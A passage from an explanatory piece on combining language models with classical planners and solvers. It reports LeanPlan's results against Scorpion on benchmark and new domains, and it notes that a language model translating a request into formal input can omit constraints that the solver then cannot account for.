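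LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner of this kind. In three new domains, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. Pereira and colleagues had not published these domains before the experiments, so the model could not have memorized solutions to them. LeanPlan left most of the tasks unsolved, but it guarantees that each plan it returns is as short as possible, which no system that acts on a language model's scores can do.

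All of this requires a formal description of the problem. When the user supplies only ordinary language, a model can translate it into the planner's input format, and Corrêa and colleagues cite extensive work on this. Cao and Yuan describe similar work for scheduling, in which models turn a request into code for a traditional solver. The solver then handles the lookahead, but it can't account for anything the translation leaves out. If the model omits the post office's closing time, even a perfect solver may put the groceries first, and its plan will pass every check.
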